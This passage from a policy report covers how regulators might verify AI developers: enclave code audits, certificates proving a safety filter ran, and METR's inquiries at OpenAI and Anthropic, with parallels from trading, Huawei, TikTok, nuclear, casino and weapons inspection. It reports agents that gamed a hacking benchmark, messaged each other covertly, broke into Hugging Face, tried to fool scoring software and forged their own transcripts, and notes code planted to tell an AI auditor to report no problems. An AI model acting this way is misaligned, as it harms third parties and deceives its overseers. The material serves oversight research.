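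Cankaya's design is meant for rival states such as the United States and China, which are unlikely to trust each other's chips. Machines from both sides would repeat the calculation and compare results. The target is to add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, but the design is a working draft that nobody has yet built in full. False alarms could also be a serious problem, because a mismatch may come from a random memory error rather than cheating. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches.

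### AI systems as code inspectors

AI systems now write much of the code at frontier developers, and human inspectors can't keep up with it. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 12 working years to read ten million lines. An AI inspector could read much faster, work inside the developer's perimeter, and release only a verdict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the operator can also wipe the AI's memory afterwards, which is impossible with a human inspector.

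*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype built at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The developer first fingerprints every file so that it can't swap one during the audit. An AI auditor, meant to run in an enclave, then searches the code and answers the inspector's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can release at most 80 bits, less than a third of a typical 256-bit encryption key. Repeated sessions would raise that limit.

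Rowstron tested the system on 21 published research projects, and each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. When the inspector had the wrong paper for a project, the system correctly concluded every time that the code didn't implement that paper. It also found that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions, but the code didn't yet contain those limits. A regulator could similarly check whether a developer's code contains the safeguards its policy describes.

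The system was less reliable on matters of judgement. Three of its questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, did not concern the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Regulators should probably ask narrow factual questions and repeat them.

They would also have to trust the AI model that does the reading. Rowstron emulated the enclave and used Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, so parts of the code would have been sent off-site. The developer also provides the account for the model it wants the auditor to use. A real inspection would need a model that the regulator chooses, running inside the enclave. Even then, the model may miss the same flaws as the system that wrote the code. In the experiment with sabotaged research, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to pin down most of the planted flaws.

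A dishonest developer could also hide instructions in its code telling the auditor to report no problems. Rowstron's system can't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read. Only the developer can decrypt that record, so a regulator would need a legal right to demand it.

Finally, the code that the AI reads has to be the code that runs. Imamura proposes checking this with two enclaves. One builds the program from the secret source code and certifies the fingerprints of both. The other audits the same source code and certifies the verdict. If the source code's fingerprint is the same in both certificates, and the program's fingerprint matches that of the running program, the inspector knows that the running program came from the audited code without seeing the program or the code. Imamura's prototype produces only the audit certificate, by running an ordinary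 security scanner on a Python script. The developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the regulator should specify the tests in advance.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

If a law required a developer to run an approved filter on every request to its chatbot, a system that Jin, Duan and colleagues built could supply most of the evidence of compliance (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The regulator would still have to approve the filter, do the sampling and write the report.

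1. **Commitment.** The developer puts the filter, its settings and the code that passes messages to the model into one program. The regulator builds the program from source and records its fingerprint, *m*, as the approved version.
2. **Start-up.** An enclave loads the program and measures its fingerprint. The developer then adds its secret instructions for the chatbot, which the regulator never sees.
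3. **Answering.** A user sends a question, *x*. The program applies the filter, gets a response, *r*, from the model, and asks the enclave for a certificate. The enclave signs *m* together with *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), a fingerprint of the question and response.
4. **Checking.** The regulator opens ordinary customer accounts, asks its own questions and checks the certificates. A changed filter gives the wrong *m*, and an altered response gives the wrong *d*.
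5. **Sampling.** The developer might send some customers through a second server with no filter. If 1% of answers bypass the filter, 300 random answers give a 95% chance of finding at least one without a valid certificate. The regulator can also compare the number of certificates with the number of answers the developer billed for.
6. **Report.** If 3,000 sampled answers all have valid certificates, the regulator can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of answers to accounts like its own bypassed the filter.

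In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues detected all ten changes to the filter's code and all 200 changes to certificates or responses. Answers took 25% to 38% longer to generate, and each certificate added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but the increase, from one cent to 19 cents an hour, is trivial compared with the cost of running a frontier model.

This method is practical for frontier models because the model can stay outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 through its normal connection. The certificate therefore shows that the filter program ran, but it does not identify the model behind it, which would require one of the other checks. Agents that take many steps would need more certificates. *KNOX* (2026) signs each model call, sub-task and stop, so an inspector can check the whole run.

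Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A developer could run such a filter every time and have a valid certificate for every answer, yet still let nearly half of the unsafe material through. The regulator's report should therefore also give the filter's measured catch rate.

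## What outside evaluators saw inside the companies

Secure hardware can prove that a filter ran, but it can't show why an AI agent attacked another company or how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research. To find out, evaluators have had to go into the companies, read the logs and question the staff. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did this at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

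### Six days with OpenAI's logs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

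OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At its peak on 11 July, the attack accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board.

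METR also concludes from the logs that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring software, rather than to steal answer keys. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't got the flag in the intended way, so they set out to learn how the software worked and how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, and the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

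Hugging Face could see intruding agents in its own systems, but it couldn't have seen the messages that recruited them or the reasoning behind their actions. Their motive matters for deciding what OpenAI should fix. Judging by the logs, the problems appear to be impossible tasks and a package store that let supposedly isolated agents communicate. A regulator that assumed the agents wanted the answers might instead order the company to guard its answer keys better.

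One visit would not have been enough. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data in its first report, and noted in its second that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back each time, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the cheating.

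The inquiry also found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained forged passages, all of them small. An inspector who relies on logs to enforce rules therefore has to check whether the AI has altered them, as well as whether the company has. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, METR urges companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

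METR's reading of the logs was imperfect too. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The data also left out a small part of the activity. The counts are probably good enough to show the scale of what happened, but a regulator that wanted to fine OpenAI over a particular agent's conduct would need people to check that agent's transcripts.

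### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR was studying a trend rather than an incident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up comes from AI itself. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. A passage from METR's report that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes lists what else it received:

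- measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts;
- the computation that Anthropic spent on training in each area;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
- the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

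The result depends considerably on the method. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Someone who saw only the published numbers could reasonably think that progress had barely sped up. METR's range starts above the lowest of these results, presumably in part because of evidence it couldn't publish.

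This conclusion would have been hard to reach from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The scores of unreleased models make that argument untenable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could also "confidently" rule out growth in training computation as the cause. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed for that check.

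METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. It guesses about 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If a government tried to limit automated AI research by capping how far AI could accelerate a developer's work, the regulator would have to prove how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR could only guess at that after eleven weeks with what it called unprecedented access. A limit on something inspectors can count, such as the computation a company assigns to research agents, would be much easier to enforce.

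### Two versions of a risk report

While it was at Anthropic, METR also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

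The public statement was not exactly false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report would probably have missed this possibility. Illinois's auditors will have to make judgements like METR's from 2028.

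METR (2026) had found a more basic error in Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR reviewed the section on automated research, which relied partly on a staff survey, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was also small, and METR thought its results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk. It still agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model in question, and it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

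### Who decides what the public reads

METR published its conclusions each time, but the companies had a say in how much of the evidence readers could see, on terms that varied between visits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early example, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence to be released. Anthropic had more control over an October review of a different section of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let the company veto publication altogether.

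| Work by METR in 2026 | What it worked from | The company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Tests of internal models and non-public evidence | Approval of non-public evidence | Nothing else important, except where the report notes it |
| Inquiry at OpenAI, July to August | Messages, transcripts and staff answers | Redaction of any non-public information | Most quotations of the agents' reasoning, and some figures |
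| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research pace, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's short review of one document, over which it had a veto. It removed most of the key evidence when METR had seen eleven weeks of internal data, even though it then had only a right to redact. This is probably because the internal data contained far more secrets. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the deeper an evaluator's access, the less of the resulting evidence a company will be willing to publish.

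At OpenAI, the investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. The company allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. This restriction is fairly mild, because readers can still follow the argument. The Anthropic redactions are more serious. Mowshowitz notes that they cover the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing, which is the part a government would most want to examine.

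At Anthropic, METR secured the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would have mistaken the benchmark index for the main evidence. METR also described in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out, though it found some of this evidence hard to describe without revealing confidential details.

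A regulator wouldn't necessarily face the same limits. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let federal officials request a verifier's full report, so redactions would keep information from the public but not from the enforcer. No such rule applies to METR's work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz has therefore endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

### Why developers hold evidence back

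Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computation or training, is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as a solution, since they can see this information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

For the November assessment, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument has some merit, because METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and rivals could have learned from its evidence which methods were worth copying. If AI development is already moving too fast, publishing that evidence could make the problem worse.

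The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more for any given passage. One remedy would be to let a second team of evaluators read the redacted evidence under the same duty of confidentiality. That would be particularly useful here because METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it.

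Developers also have to consider how well an evaluator protects what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near misses. They are a good reason to keep the evidence on the developer's own machines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic can still require redactions.

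Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI inquiry, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She writes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, and that outside scientists can't contribute to safety standards without the facts. She adds that if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

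Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can't interpret it that well, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra was hoping to make trust in METR's judgement unnecessary.

### What an invited visitor can't test

These visits are good evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory and learn things the company's published reports leave out. In October, METR and Redwood Research also used deep access to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found gaps, and OpenAI widened the monitoring. The companies let evaluators publish at least some unwelcome findings. Less than two months after its chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and shortly before its planned stock-market debut, Anthropic let METR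 report that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as before.

But METR was there at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI decided what METR's inquiry would cover. The inquiry did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. On some of these matters, the European Commission has only the company's written answers.

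OpenAI also assembled the data. By METR's account, it did so generously and supplied more whenever the investigators found a gap. A company that expected the gaps to cost it 3% of its turnover might be much less helpful. After its first review for Anthropic, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report for that review.

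An evaluator who works by invitation also has to think about future invitations. METR says it was aware throughout the OpenAI inquiry that a damaging report might discourage other companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure, because METR still needs developers to grant it access. An inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about offending the developer.

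Finally, these visits have the same weakness as CAISI's voluntary evaluations, because a company with something serious to hide could simply have declined them.

### Grading the assurance

Brundage and colleagues, whose group AVERI took part in Google's enclave pilot, want auditors to state how much confidence an audit deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the outside testing that developers already arrange. Higher levels require more access and cover more of the company. Level 4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it strong enough to verify an international treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

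METR's work at Anthropic probably went beyond level 1 in depth, but it addressed only one question and wasn't designed to defeat deception. Distinguishing between levels helps enforcement because it stops a company from presenting a friendly three-day visit as proof of compliance. A legislature could also specify a level for each boundary. A cap on computation agreed between rival countries would need something close to level 4, which nobody can yet provide for a whole company.

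### The EU code's terms for outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, makes outside evaluation the default for models with systemic risk. A signatory may skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator.

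Qualified evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, adequate security and an agreement to protect confidential information. In return, the developer must give them enough access, time and computing power to do the work, and must not store or analyse their test inputs and the model's answers without permission. This restriction is a voluntary counterpart to the Commission's power to switch off a provider's logs.

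The code is stricter about publication than METR's contracts, at least for released models. Signatories must give a number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Evaluators have to follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but that procedure can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic's redactions have no end date. The code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

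If regulators applied the same idea to internal evidence, a company could keep a passage secret for a fixed period and would then have to justify an extension. Much of what could help a rival in November 2026 will be out of date within a year or two, so publishing it eventually may do only modest harm.

But the code does not replace a right of inspection. The developer chooses the evaluators who work on a model before its release, and their job is to test the model, not to search the company's records or question its staff. An evaluator working under the code would probably have had no right to see the message logs at OpenAI or the research data at Anthropic.

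## How inspectors gained access in other industries

Inspectors in several other industries have faced the same problems as METR, sometimes for decades and with legal authority. The organizations they inspected also had trade secrets to protect, and some handed over incomplete material. The regulator lost the dispute closest to AI, which concerned the software of private trading firms.

### Trading firms' source code

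On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash, a sudden collapse and recovery in US share prices. Two years later, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), responded by proposing *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015). The rules would have required automated traders, about 420 firms by the agency's estimate, to keep their source code in a repository with a record of every important change. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected the repository on request, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*.

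The firms objected that the code was their most valuable property and that hackers might steal it from the government. Several also said that code alone wouldn't explain a trading failure, because a program's behaviour depends on its settings and the market data it receives. They suggested that investigators would also need log files. The advocacy group Better Markets supported the proposal, arguing that regulators couldn't reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

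The agency said the firms had misunderstood it and that it had never planned to store their code. Its revision, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), added log files to the records that firms had to keep for five years and required the commissioners to vote before staff could see any code. Staff investigating a possible violation would use a subpoena, and staff supervising the markets would use a new "special call". The accompanying explanation mentioned secure ways to read the code, such as at the firm's premises or on computers with no network connection.

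The vote to publish the revision was two to one, the futures industry body FIA (2016) reported. The dissenter, Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, made three objections that an AI developer could repeat almost word for word:

- A firm can challenge the scope and timing of a subpoena before it complies, but it would have had no say over a special call. Since both needed a vote, the special call wouldn't even have been faster.
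- The secure ways of reading code appeared only in the explanation, so the rule itself didn't oblige the agency to use them or to return the code afterwards.
- Supervisors could have passed the code to the agency's enforcement staff, who would then have had no need for a subpoena.

Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep secrets. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million records from its personnel office, and an attack had crashed the CFTC's servers hours after firms learned that the revision was coming.

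In 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted three to two to drop the whole plan. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) says the agency won't pursue rules that make firms disclose source code without a subpoena. One commissioner in the majority called the original plan "likely unconstitutional", though no court ruled on it. Even Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, thought parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far".

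The CFTC spent nearly five years seeking a power that would have added fairly little, because it could already get code with a subpoena. Giancarlo's first objection is much like the one that decided the Los Angeles motel case. An AI law could avoid much of this opposition by giving developers a few days to object to a judge and by specifying where inspectors will read the code. It should also cover logs from the start.

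### Huawei's code and Huawei's equipment

Unlike the trading firms, Huawei agreed to let security specialists read its source code. The Chinese manufacturer supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and internet networks and wanted to keep selling it there. In November 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined that equipment and its source code for security flaws. The centre operated under an agreement with the government rather than an inspection statute.

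Huawei owned the centre, employed its specialists and agreed its budget. The government oversaw their work through the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and later through GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes the protections against company influence. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. Every year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit for 2019 found no major concerns, although Huawei had missed the deadline for 8 of 57 requests for hardware and software.

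The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 evaluations of single products that year, along with four of larger network installations. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The NCSC concluded that the defects came from poor engineering, not from interference by the Chinese state.

The centre had much more trouble showing that it was reading the right code. Network equipment runs binaries, which are machine-readable files built from source code. To check that the source code it had been given matched the equipment, the centre had to build the binary itself and compare it with the one in the equipment. It first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the parts of the code for features that British operators had bought. The centre seems to have received the full code only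 from 2017. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was precisely the code running in British networks.

By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had matched eight builds. Each match required a special project, because Huawei's normal build process didn't produce binaries that anyone else could reproduce. Huawei also supplied different operators with different versions of the same product, so the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

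The inspectors found it easier to identify flaws than to get Huawei to stop producing them. While fixing a serious set of vulnerabilities in 2019, Huawei added a command that switched off other security checks. The oversight board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, but the immediate cause was American sanctions. The NCSC feared the sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products in ways the centre couldn't adequately check.

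The sanctions also made it hard for the inspectors' centre to buy testing tools, because it was legally part of Huawei. In November 2020 it moved to a separate company. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Both problems arose because the inspectors depended on the company they inspected. A regulator with its own staff and a statutory power would have avoided them.

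The main lesson for AI is to require proof that the code under inspection matches the deployed system before inspectors start reading it. A regulator could require developers to make their software builds reproducible, as the oversight board recommended to Huawei. Model weights are easier to match than source code because nobody has to rebuild them. Inspectors can fingerprint the weight file directly, but they still need proof, perhaps from a secure enclave, that this file produces the deployed model's answers.

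### TikTok's two billion lines

The United States considered a similar arrangement for TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Under a draft agreement from 2022, the American software company Oracle would have stored US users' data, reviewed the source code and built the app from the code it had reviewed. Building the app itself would have spared Oracle most of the Huawei centre's difficulty in matching binaries to source code. TikTok voluntarily began carrying out parts of the plan, but the government never signed the agreement.

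Congress instead passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and TikTok sued. Its petition referred to "millions of lines of software code", CBS News reported. The government told the court that there were about two billion lines, 40 times as many as in the Windows operating system, that engineers made about 1,000 changes a day, and that Oracle would need three years to review all the code.

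Even three years looks optimistic for human reviewers. At 400 lines an hour, reading two billion lines would take about 2,500 working years, so Oracle would have needed more than 800 full-time readers to finish in that time, or software that did most of the reading. By then, engineers would have made more than a million further changes.

In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, accepting that officials could reasonably doubt their ability to monitor the safeguards the companies had promised. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the majority assumed that the strictest standard for laws affecting speech applied and still found the sale-or-ban rule narrow enough. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a joint venture with Oracle among its main investors later took over TikTok's US business.

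The government objected partly because reviewing the code would take too long and partly because it didn't trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. AI systems could now read two billion lines much faster than Oracle's staff could have in 2022, but no code review can show what a company will do with the next change. A regulator inspecting an AI developer would do better to identify the code that matters to a particular boundary and check changes to it as they happen. For a cap on computation, that code is the programs that assign jobs to chips and record their use.

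### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations some of its inspectors full-time at American nuclear plants. It began doing so in 1974, as a trial, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* credits these inspectors with 50 years of direct contributions to safety. The agency normally assigns at least two to each operating plant, for a total of more than 100 nationwide. They visit the control room, watch maintenance and tests, and read the plant's own reports of problems.

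Federal rules give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and followed the plant's security and radiation procedures. The company must also provide an office, and the NRC suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

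Nuclear inspectors have nearly the access that the open letter on embedded evaluators requests from AI developers. Anthropic has also given METR staff desks and equipment, but it can withdraw them, whereas a nuclear operator that turned its inspectors away would break the rules under which it runs the reactor.

An inspector who works at the same nuclear plant for years may start to see problems as its managers do. The NRC (2022) therefore limits each posting to seven years. It also discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with people who work there. Most inspectors live near the plant, so a new posting can mean moving a family. AI inspectors would be easier to rotate because several leading developers have offices in the same city. But it would be harder to keep them socially separate from the developers'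 employees, since many inspectors would come from the small group of specialists who have worked at these companies or hope to.

Inspectors who are on site every day can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were working at the plant. They had access to the evidence, but nobody recognized what it meant in time.

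Resident inspectors would probably be most useful for enforcing limits on internal use of AI, such as a limit on automated research. An inspector who attends meetings and talks to engineers every week could see AI taking over more of the work, while an annual auditor would have to rely on what staff remember.

### Fingerprints on the casino floor

Nevada checks slot machines before casinos can use them. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Approval of gaming device or inter-casino linked system required* makes a casino liable to discipline if it runs a machine that state regulators haven't approved. The Gaming Control Board can order a machine's removal if it withdraws approval. The manufacturer pays for the inspection, according to the Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions*, and revised software usually counts as a modification that needs its own review.

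Regulators examine some parts of software more closely than others. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2010) concentrates on the "control program", the code that determines whether a player wins. This includes the code that generates random numbers, pays winners, keeps the accounts and verifies the software. The Commission's *Independent Laboratory Registration Procedures and Requirements* (2012) sets rules for registering private laboratories to do inspections.

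To show whether a casino has changed the program since it was approved, the laboratory records a digital fingerprint of the approved version. A state agent can later open a machine on the casino floor, compute the fingerprint of the program inside and compare the two. The agent doesn't have to read or understand the code, because changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Some places do this remotely. In Canada, SLGA's *Central Systems Slot Machine Standards* (2022), from Saskatchewan's gambling regulator, includes requirements for verifying slot programs through a central computer system.

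In the worst breach of Nevada's system, Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Gaming Control Board, used his access in the early 1990s to rig slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a certain pattern. His job was to look for flaws in slot machine software. An AI regulator that checks models with its own software would need a second team to check that software, and should not let one employee both write the test and run it.

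Nevada's method works well for confirming that a developer has released the model that evaluators tested, but it helps much less in deciding whether that model should have passed. A slot machine must return, on average, at least 75% of the money players bet. A laboratory can calculate that figure from the machine's program, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon.

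### Chemical plants and biology laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspectors to go almost anywhere. Any member state can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, according to a primer by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The accused country cannot refuse, and the treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. Only specially designated inspectors can take part, under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

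Chemical companies accepted this partly because of managed access, which lets the host hide secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The host can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances listed in the treaty;
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
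- in exceptional cases, allow only individual inspectors into a sensitive area.

A host that uses these protections must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. This condition prevents hosts from using managed access to refuse inspection. For example, a company that covers a tank might let inspectors take a sample from the pipe below it.

The same approach could work in a data centre. Inspectors could count chips and read power meters while the developer covers the screens that show its training method. They could pick 20 of 200 server rooms at random to inspect. They could also check the developer's code with a program that reports only "true" or "false", much like a chemical test that reports only listed substances.

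It is unclear how well challenge inspections work in practice, because no country had requested one by 2021. Requesting one means accusing another government, which can damage relations and embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The convention has relied on routine visits to declared plants instead. A domestic AI regulator would face less diplomatic difficulty, but it might also hesitate if every unscheduled visit amounted to a public accusation. If it already inspected developers regularly, an extra visit would seem less accusatory.

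Governments tried to write comparable rules for biological weapons and failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification measures. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks broke down in the summer of 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

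The risk to trade secrets was one of the main American objections to the Biological Weapons Protocol. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the US negotiator argued that even ordinary features of a biology plant could be valuable to a rival. Its total capacity reveals the size of the market and the likely profit, and the arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. He thought managed access would help little, because a company would have to hide so much that it might look guilty. A competitor or hostile government could then make a false accusation that the company could refute only by revealing its secrets.

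Mahley also thought the inspections wouldn't work. Chemical weapons require toxic, corrosive ingredients, so the plants that make them are few and recognisable, but almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. The draft would have covered an almost random selection of these sites and sent inspectors to a random selection of those covered. American officials concluded that even the most intrusive visits physically possible wouldn't produce reliable information.

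Historians and officials disagree about how much the American decision mattered. Dando and Whitby (2025) present it as the end of the negotiations. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the negotiations would have reached an impasse anyway, because some countries had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Either way, trade secrets were not the only reason the protocol failed. The chemical industry had secrets too, but inspectors at chemical plants could expect to find something. A government that wants AI developers to risk exposing their secrets needs to show that inspectors can find out what they are sent to learn.

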